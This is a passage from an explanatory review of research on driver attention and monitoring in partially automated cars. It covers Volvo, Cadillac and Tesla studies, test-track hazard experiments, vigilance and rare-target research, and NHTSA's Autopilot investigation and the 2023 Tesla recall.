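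The 17 appears to be a comparison with manual driving, although the correction notice describes it as a change since the beginning of the study. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same drivers in *Rinse and repeat*. They found that the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving, and 9.55 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first half. The increase over time was therefore smaller than 17-fold, though still large.

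Both multiples also rest on very little driving. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second half, up from 0.5% in the first. In the second half, all the drivers combined used Pilot Assist on motorways and similar roads for only about an hour, so the 17-fold figure is based on less than four minutes of hands-off driving. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 88. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

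Reagan and colleagues then added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software between groups, first to keep the lane centring active in more places and later to make the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, pressing the car's controls, eating or grooming.

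| Group | Total time with Pilot Assist | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 drivers) | 2.6 hours | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Second (10 drivers) | 3.0 hours | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Third (9 drivers) | 25.9 hours | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in the first two groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, and later more distracted. This looks like behavioural adaptation, with drivers staying cautious until they trusted the system. But the second group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the final two weeks, so a few long periods of eating while driving could have greatly affected its figure.

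Drivers in the third group were distracted for more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. They had also used it far more. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt sooner. With 18 hours of Pilot Assist use in the first two weeks, the third group could have fully adapted within days, and a comparison between two-week periods would not have shown the change.

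Other explanations are possible, because the researchers had changed their recruitment rules to favour frequent motorway drivers and the third group's training emphasised the benefits of the automation more. The 30% figure also covers activities with very different risks. Drivers in this group spent less than 1% of their Pilot Assist time typing or otherwise manipulating a phone, although they held one much more often.

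The third group's data are still useful for studying attention reminders, because its cars had the strongest ones. When its drivers took both hands off the wheel, they kept them off for about 4 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the first group in the second half of its month. Volvo representatives thought the updates should have had this effect. Yet the third group was also the most distracted. Better reminders may get drivers to hold the wheel without making them less distracted, but the groups differed in too many ways to prove it.

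A larger American study suggests otherwise. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, lent instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* covers about 70,000 miles driven with both steering and speed automated. It found that drivers did other things at the wheel, but that this was not related to whether they were using the automation.

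That is a much bigger sample than any in the Volvo studies, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets. Averaging may explain the disagreement. Over the whole month, the first two Volvo groups were both distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12% in manual driving. An analyst who looked only at these totals would conclude that Pilot Assist did not increase distraction, and would miss the reversal halfway through the month. It is uncertain whether something similar happened among NHTSA's drivers, whose cars may just have been less capable and so harder to trust.

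### Where drivers look when automation starts and stops

People who own a partly automated car have had longer to adapt to it than people who borrow one. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways and asked whether inattention builds up the longer Autopilot runs, as the vigilance decrement would predict. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, drivers looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

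A person cannot tire of watching within moments of starting. These owners seem to have switched on Autopilot expecting to have spare attention, which suggests a habit or a decision.

Drivers behave differently with a hands-free system that has a camera. The AgeLab lent 14 people a 2018 Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise for a month each, starting in April 2018. They drove about 5,500 miles with the system on, and it handed back steering or all control 265 times. In the ten seconds before these events, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time, as the system allows, and directed 80% of their glances to the road.

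Drivers looked at the road less when Super Cruise asked them to take over. The share of glances at the road fell to 69%, while the share at the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had happened. Their glances started to return to the road only about six seconds after the request. Tesla's silent reminder had a similar side effect, so designers need to consider where a message appears as well as when.

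Drivers also took longer to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel (2.4 seconds) than if at least one hand was on it (1.8 seconds). At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The delay was not necessarily dangerous, because in most of these events the car kept controlling its speed, and Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver steers. It would matter more if the system failed without asking the driver to take over.

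In everyday Level 2 driving, people often take over without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 twenty-second clips of takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The cars ran openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either drive the car or record what the factory system does. The analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued in the same lane, leaving out turns, planned lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off.

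Many drivers therefore notice that they need to act and do so, but the danger often continues to grow for a moment after they take over. Wang and Zhou measured this by time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 40 metres and closes at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver's braking takes 1.2 seconds to have any effect, the gap will have shrunk to 28 metres by then and the time to collision to 2.8 seconds.

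In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The gap was already closing and no car slows down instantly, so this does not mean that taking over made things worse. However, even a driver who reacts correctly needs a margin, and one who looks up late has already used some of it.

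The clips contain video of the road but none of the driver, so they cannot show whether people who took over late had been looking away. They also include only times when somebody took over. A driver who never noticed the need to brake would not appear in the data unless the automation switched off for some other reason.

### Why a month of video cannot settle the safety question

The Volvos, Cadillacs and Teslas that the volunteers borrowed were from model years 2017 to 2020, and NHTSA's study was over by 2018. The Teslas and Volvos relied on steering-wheel torque, while the Cadillacs monitored gaze. The openpilot recordings include newer cars but don't show the driver. We therefore don't know whether people learn to satisfy a current camera system as quickly as the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a torque sensor. Drivers could learn that a glance of a fifth of a second resets Ford's timer,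 but nobody observed this in these studies.

The volunteers may not be typical either. Twelve of the 14 Tesla drivers were men, and every Volvo driver had at least some college education. The AgeLab turned away Super Cruise volunteers who had recently had a police-reported crash or several traffic violations. People who know that a camera is recording them may also behave better than usual, at least at first. If they gradually forgot about the camera, that would explain some of their apparent adaptation to the automation. Comparison with manual driving in the same car partly checks for this, and distraction in manual driving did rise in two of the three Volvo groups.

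Above all, crashes are too rare to measure in a study of this size. American police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven, so we would expect one crash across about 41 studies the size of the Tesla one. Recording even ten crashes would take some 5 million miles, and ten would be far too few to usefully compare two kinds of reminder.

Researchers therefore measure glances, hands and distraction instead of crashes. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* describes a statistical model, based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, that reproduces the pattern of their glances. Researchers can use it to simulate where drivers look instead of waiting for accidents, but the results still depend on assumptions about what the car does while the driver looks away. Reagan and colleagues note that eating or using a phone should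 be safer with automation than without it, other things being equal, but that nobody has demonstrated this. It is also unclear whether automation prevents more crashes than the additional distraction causes.

None of these studies had a group of drivers who used the same automation without reminders. A driver who looked away more in week 4 than in week 1 might have looked away even more if the car had never warned her. To measure the reminders' effect, researchers have to give them to some drivers and withhold them from others.

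## Controlled experiments on reminders, gaze and missed hazards

On a test track, researchers can remind some drivers but not others to watch the road, then stage a failure that would be too dangerous in traffic. In most of these experiments, reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road. But drivers who are watching the road may still fail to deal with a hazard. In one experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they had looked at, some of them with their hands on the wheel.

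### Prompts after two seconds, seven seconds or never

In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) put 56 people in a prototype Level 2 car for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter in the car gave them distracting tasks, such as sending an email. The car prompted one group after 2 seconds of looking away from the road, another after 7 seconds, and a third not at all. Each prompt began as a visual alert. If the driver did not respond within 5 seconds, the seat also vibrated, and after another 5 seconds the car added a sound.

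Drivers with the 2-second prompt watched the road most over the whole experiment. Their attention did not rise just after a prompt, though, probably because the prompt came before they had become very inattentive. Attention rose clearly after the 7-second prompt because it came only when drivers had stopped watching altogether. Judging the two designs by how much attention rose after each prompt would therefore favor the 7-second prompt, even though drivers who had it watched the road less overall.

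The experimenters had not told the drivers what the prompts were for, so some may have looked up just to find out what was wrong. Others ignored the visual alert until the seat vibrated. In a separate experiment by the same team, drivers took back control 1.3 seconds after an alert that included a seat vibration, but 4.8 seconds after a purely visual one.

The experimenter also made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a task. When an alert accompanied the drift, 1 of 54 drivers had to be told to take over, compared with 23 of 49 without an alert. The condition without an alert is closer to what Level 2 drivers must be ready for.

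Prompts seem to work better when ignoring them has consequences. Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested 25 drivers in a prototype that penalised them for ignoring its alerts, and found that they complied substantially more. Green had worked at General Motors, and the team wanted to validate a design close to production, so independent replication would be useful. Compliance is also a weak measure of attention, since the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel could comply without paying attention.

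Prompts may also do little for a driver who is absorbed in something else. AlphaGalileo's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes two experiments in which the car made conversation with the driver. In the first, people who answered prompts about the driving took over most promptly, and even unrelated conversation was better than none. In the second, the drivers also had a mentally demanding task, and the prompts made almost no difference. *Driving engagement in partially automated driving*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes that task as engaging and rewarding. Using a phone is too, so prompts may work better on bored drivers than on distracted ones, who need them most.

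### Drivers who hit an obstacle they had looked at

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what happens when reminders work and the driver looks at the road. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, for three experiments on a Swedish test track. Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary rubbish bag (full) or inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid it. The object had been briefly visible on a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

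| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short request to supervise | None | None, because the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual | Eyes | 5 (31%) |
| 3, first half | 30 | Half an hour of training | Eyes | 7 (23%) |
| 3, second half | 30 | Half an hour of training | Eyes and hands | 9 (30%) |

In the first experiment, drivers got no reminders and were not allowed to use their phones. More than a third still looked away or closed their eyes for over 8 seconds at least once. One gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the object appeared. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, saw something similar in a simulated Level 3 car, where people with no other task looked at the car's display for long periods.

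In the other two experiments, a member of the research team watched the driver's face on video and triggered a reminder when the driver looked away for 3.4 seconds, or too much over a longer period. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. But the drivers looked away more often than those in the first (664 times an hour compared with 566), so they spent only slightly more of their time looking ahead (82% compared with 79%). The reminders, perhaps with some help from the manual, mainly replaced long glances away with shorter ones.

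The training in the third experiment was much more thorough than anything a car buyer is likely to get. It included videos of risky situations and a warning that the car would not detect objects on the road. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers hit the object. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) did.

The reminders may still have prevented some crashes. No group without reminders faced an object that the car did not brake for, so the crash rate without them could have been 28% or twice that. No one drove the course manually for comparison either. The experiments do show that a driver can meet a good gaze monitor's requirements and still fail to act.

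The third experiment compared drivers who had to hold the wheel with drivers who did not. Nine of the 30 drivers under the hands-on rule crashed despite reminders, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand. Seven of the 30 drivers without the rule crashed. With so few drivers, the rule's true effect could plausibly be anything from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower to one 29 points higher, so the result does not show that holding the wheel is useless. But Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the timing of the same 76 drivers' reactions and found that the rule did not make them respond earlier.

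Crashes were still linked to where drivers looked. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the whole half hour, in which 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. A monitor that detected this pattern could have identified many of them in advance.

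### Why they did not act

Drivers who trusted the car acted late or not at all. Pipkorn and colleagues found that only people who reported high trust in the car crashed, and some of them never touched the wheel. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. One driver was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would.

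This is good evidence about expectations, but the drivers rated their trust only after the event. Drivers who had just hit the rubbish bag had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car, while those who had swerved around it had a reason to say they hadn't. Ratings taken before the object appeared would have been more convincing.

Some drivers may also have looked at the object without noticing it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not seen it until the car in front swerved, although they had looked at it when it was visible on the bend. Victor and colleagues think that drivers mostly saw the object and wrongly predicted what their own car would do, but acknowledge that they have not ruled out that some looked without noticing.

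Other experiments make the prediction account more plausible. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, had people do visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they detected a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard. This is compatible with the Volvo results, because the participants only had to recognise the hazard, while a Level 2 driver also has to decide whether the car is already dealing with it.

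That decision may take time even when the driver looks promptly. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, automation made no consistent difference to how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. But drivers using automation began their first manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

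Staged hazards have drawbacks too. The Volvo drivers knew they were in a study, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene, and they would probably have steered on a real road. But people also tend to behave well with an experimenter in the back seat, and a car owner has months rather than half an hour to learn to trust the car. These biases work in opposite directions, so we cannot use the 28% to estimate how often drivers would fail in traffic.

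### Hazards missed after forty minutes

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether Mackworth's vigilance decrement also occurs in automated driving. Participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that they detected 30% fewer hazards by the end than at the start. They also reacted more slowly and found the watching demanding and stressful, although they had no driving to do. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that detection declined by as much as 21% in a follow-up experiment.

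Researchers who want to measure a decline within 40 minutes have to present hazards far more often than drivers meet them on a motorway. This probably makes the hazards easier to notice, because people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even at the start of a session.

### How rarity raises the miss rate

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

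When targets are rare, observers seem to become more reluctant to report them, as in many vigilance experiments, and they also give up the search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with hits. Haste may explain some of the misses, since people caught many of their mistakes when other researchers let them correct their last answer. A driver who has three seconds to react has no chance to correct a miss.

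Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists tested by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, and 12% of the same cancers when they were common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, even in novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

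People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A driver who often corrects a car's poor lane-keeping may therefore be no better prepared for a stationary lorry.

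The comparison with driving is imperfect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Motorway hazards are more like Mackworth's double steps, because the driver cannot pause the scene to search it again.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert and to test them. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the software then shows whether it had planted one.

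Suppose a screener examines 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a planted weapon. She reports 16 of the weapons and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless bags, so her hit rate is 80%, her false-alarm rate is 5% and *d′* is about 2.5. If her hit rate falls next month, her employer can use the false-alarm rate to tell whether she has become worse at recognising weapons or only more reluctant to report them. If the software had instead asked her to press a key every few minutes, she could have passed every check without finding any weapons. Attention reminders in cars have the same limitation, because a driver can respond to every reminder and still miss a hazard.

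Twenty planted weapons are too few to judge one screener fairly, because the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. With 200, it shrinks to about 6. The method also measures only how well screeners detect the kinds of threat in the software. If planted images look slightly different from real ones, screeners may learn to spot the difference instead of the weapon.

Planting threats could improve detection as well as measure it. If one real bag in 100,000 contains a weapon and the software plants one in every 50 bags, the screener sees a weapon about once in 50 bags. Under the rule for equally bad errors, she then needs evidence favoring a weapon by only 49 to one before reporting it, instead of about 100,000 to one. This should lead her to miss fewer real weapons but search more innocent passengers.

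Laboratory results partly support this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Pairing people up, forcing them to slow down and adding a second, more common kind of target all failed. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

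In a more recent experiment, people searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed it less often when researchers scattered test trials with feedback through the session. But when there were two rare targets, people improved more at finding the one that appeared more often in the test trials. A screener who regularly sees planted guns may therefore get little better at finding an unusual bomb. None of these experiments measured whether planted images help airport screeners find real weapons, and doing so would be very hard because real weapons are so rare.

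The lane drifts that experimenters triggered on the test tracks were also planted tests. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. There were still five crashes with the bag, which fits the finding that practice on one kind of target does little for another. Another possible explanation is that the car eventually steered back by itself when a driver did not react, which may have taught the driver that the car could cope. Airport software avoids this problem by telling the screener at once about a missed weapon. It also puts nobody in danger, whereas a carmaker could not let its customers' cars drift out of lane to test their attention.

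## The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

Between 2021 and 2024, NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. Crash logs let its staff compare what the car had recorded about the driver's attention with how the driver responded to a hazard. Many drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention check and still did nothing until it was too late. Tesla disputed the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. Almost all of them now have the recall's software update, but there is no public evidence that it has prevented crashes.

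### Crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot, an early stage of a defect investigation, in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) reports 11 crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla hit a vehicle at the scene of an earlier accident or other emergency. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. From the start, NHTSA planned to examine how Tesla monitors and enforces the driver's attention and how the cars detect obstacles.

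In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then the agency had identified 16 crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on motorways. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to take over.

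Investigators had detailed logs for 11 of these crashes. In all 11, the car registered hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four of those nine gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. (NHTSA also writes that only two drivers got an alert in the last five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts.)

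On either count, at most two drivers got an alert between five minutes and one minute before the crash. The volunteers new to Autopilot whom Mueller and colleagues observed got a warning about every three miles, so they would have averaged about one and a half each in four minutes at 110 kilometres an hour. The drivers who crashed therefore seem to have met the sensor's requirements at least as well as the volunteers did. The comparison is rough because the cars ran different software and some drivers may have switched Autopilot on less than four minutes before the crash.

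NHTSA also examined 191 crashes that were not limited to emergency scenes. It set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because the evidence was unclear. In about half of the other 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who did not intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warns about, such as ice or roads other than motorways. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a driver who has just noticed the danger will also grab the wheel.

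Tesla could argue that these crashes resulted from misuse, because it told its customers to watch the road and hold the wheel. NHTSA anticipated this argument and said that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse from the system's design. By that reasoning, a design that predictably undermines the driver's supervision can be defective even if the steering, brakes and sensors all work as intended.

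### Sorting 956 crashes

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides them into two groups. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators assessed video, event recorders and data logs in depth. For the 510 crashes in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

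| Type of crash | To August 2022 | Following year | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision with something in the car's path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Car using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little evidence | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
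| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the top three rows and left out the other 489. The frontal collisions were the most serious, with 14 deaths and 49 injuries.

For 109 of the frontal collisions in the earlier batch, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for 5 seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 40 at 5 to 10 seconds and 19 at 10 seconds or more. It would have been visible for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 crashes and for less than 2 seconds in 8.

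To see what a driver could do in that time, suppose she is travelling at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a*. Her car stops after a distance of

*v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A driver travelling at 110 kilometres an hour needs 113 metres to stop if she reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, on a dry road. She covers 46 metres before she brakes and 67 while braking. If she first sees a stationary lorry 5 seconds ahead, she has 153 metres and stops with 40 to spare. If she sees it 3 seconds ahead and can't steer around it, she hits it at about 60 kilometres an hour, and if 2 seconds ahead, at about 97.

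The 59 crashes look avoidable on these assumptions, but in the others a prompt driver might only have reduced the damage. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA says an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal collisions. This is fair only if "mitigate" includes braking so late that the car still hits the obstacle at close to full speed.

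Logs for 135 incidents recorded the driver's response. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all. The same was true of steering in 78%. One second of firm braking slows a car by only about 25 kilometres an hour.

One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene, and concluded an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. In March 2023, another Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA thought an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child, and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

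The 82% figure is less surprising given how the crashes were selected. A driver who saw a lorry eight seconds ahead and braked would usually not have crashed, so NHTSA would never have examined the car's logs. In any set of avoidable crashes, most of the drivers will have acted late. To learn whether Autopilot made late braking more common, investigators would have needed to compare these crashes with similar ones in which the driver was steering, and ideally to know how often drivers using Autopilot braked in time.

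The logs also record when drivers acted, but not why they acted late. NHTSA concluded that the drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task". That could describe someone reading a phone, or someone watching the lorry and waiting for the car to brake, much as some drivers did in Victor and colleagues' Volvo experiments. NHTSA didn't publish how many of the Tesla drivers were looking at the road, so we can't tell how many of these crashes a better gaze monitor would have prevented.

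NHTSA also found that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", and the selection of crashes does not weaken this finding. If the check had worked as intended, a driver about to ignore a visible lorry for eight seconds should usually have failed it first. The logs from the emergency scenes show that drivers could pass the check and then fail to respond to a hazard. They don't show how often this happened among the millions of drives that ended safely, but a safety check that gives no alert before so many avoidable crashes has a serious gap.

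### A weak check on a permissive system

NHTSA's main criticism, in its closing summary, was that Tesla combined a weak attention check with "permissive" operating capabilities, which led drivers to expect more from Autopilot than it could do. Drivers could easily switch it on, even in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it, and its assertive steering encouraged them to trust it. After questioning other carmakers and testing their cars, NHTSA called Tesla an outlier in the industry.

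It makes sense to judge the check and the automation together. A weak check may do little harm in a car that often wanders out of its lane, because the driver stays busy. But a car that steers well for an hour gives the driver much more time to do something else, so it needs a stronger check. Euro NCAP follows similar reasoning when it grades a Level 2 system by the lower of its scores for assistance and engagement.

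Autosteer also discouraged drivers from steering. Drivers who tried to adjust the car's path by hand met resistance, and if they pushed harder, Autosteer switched off. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. A Tesla driver who wanted to move over slightly to give a cyclist more room would have had to overcome the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on.

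This design worked poorly with torque sensing, because the driver had to twist the wheel hard enough for the car to register a hand but not so hard that Autosteer switched off. Drivers could learn to pass the check with a small nudge, but they would lose the automation if they actually steered.

Switching off Autosteer did not switch off the cruise control. If the driver overrode the steering by accident, the car kept its speed but stopped centring itself in the lane, so it drifted until somebody steered. NHTSA identified 111 crashes of this kind. In 43 of the 55 it studied in detail, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. These crashes are examples of mode confusion, in which a person acts on a wrong belief about what the machine is doing. NHTSA does not say how many of these drivers had been trying to answer an attention reminder.

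NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers use words such as "assist" or "team". The objection is plausible, but NHTSA gives no measurement of how much the name affects drivers, and the Volvo drivers trusted Pilot Assist even though its name includes "Assist".

### Tesla's objections and the missing crash rate

Tesla and NHTSA met several times between October and December 2023. Tesla then filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which covers 2,031,220 cars and lists all of them as having the defect. According to the report, in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla put responsibility on the driver, who must hold the wheel at all times, watch the road and intervene when necessary.

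Tesla also stated that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". Tesla and NHTSA agreed on the wording of the defect, but Tesla had not accepted NHTSA's account of the crashes.

The strongest argument on Tesla's side is that a list of crashes can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. That would require dividing the crashes by miles driven and comparing the rate with that of similar cars and drivers on similar roads without Autopilot. NHTSA made no such comparison. It had good reason to distrust the available rates, because Tesla generally receives crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Most of the other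 carmakers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers' claims, so comparing their crash counts with Tesla's would also be unreliable.

But NHTSA was asking only whether the attention check was adequate for a system that needs constant supervision. Even if Autopilot prevented 100 crashes and allowed 50 that an attentive driver would have avoided, Tesla could still prevent some of those 50 with a better check. The crash logs are good evidence that the old check missed drivers who needed a warning. They are much less useful for estimating how many lives a better check would save, because drivers might get annoyed and use Autopilot less, or find another way to satisfy the check.

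### The five changes in the recall

Tesla carried out the recall by sending new software to the cars over the internet, beginning in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five items.

**Mode confusion.** Tesla added an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the control stalk instead of two. With this option on, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise that nobody is steering. This could help in cases like the 111 accidental overrides, although most of those drivers had less than five seconds to react. The option was off by default in cars that received the update, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers found that drivers could also switch it off again while driving.

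Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for motorways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. They still could after the recall, but the car became stricter about attention when approaching traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs, on other roads. This is better than a periodic check because it demands attention where the driver is likely to need it. But the stricter check adds nothing on stretches of road without such controls, where a lorry can still turn across the car's path.

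**Inattention just after activation.** The car now monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on. This was a sensible time to check, because Morando and colleagues had found that Tesla owners looked down more as soon as they switched it on. Tesla later changed the check's sensitivity and the period over which it sampled the driver's behaviour. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the new settings, but did not say whether they were stricter or looser.

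Tesla introduced a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who kept failing the attention check. A driver could get a "strike" by letting an alert escalate or by receiving frequent warnings for inattention, though other conditions might also apply. After three strikes, the car forced Autopilot off, which Tesla called a strikeout. A suspension followed after three or five strikeouts, so at least 9 or 15 strikes, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.

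That allowance is generous. If each lockout in the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues had counted as a strikeout, only one of the 14 drivers would have been suspended, because the others had at most two lockouts each. More importantly, only drivers whom the old check had already caught could be suspended. In the crashes at emergency scenes, most drivers had received few or no alerts, so they would have collected few strikes however inattentive they were.

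Tesla enlarged the text of its attention alerts and moved them higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's view of the road, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y. The higher position should slightly shorten the glances at the screen that Mueller and colleagues recorded during reminders, though drivers still have to look away from the road to read the alerts.

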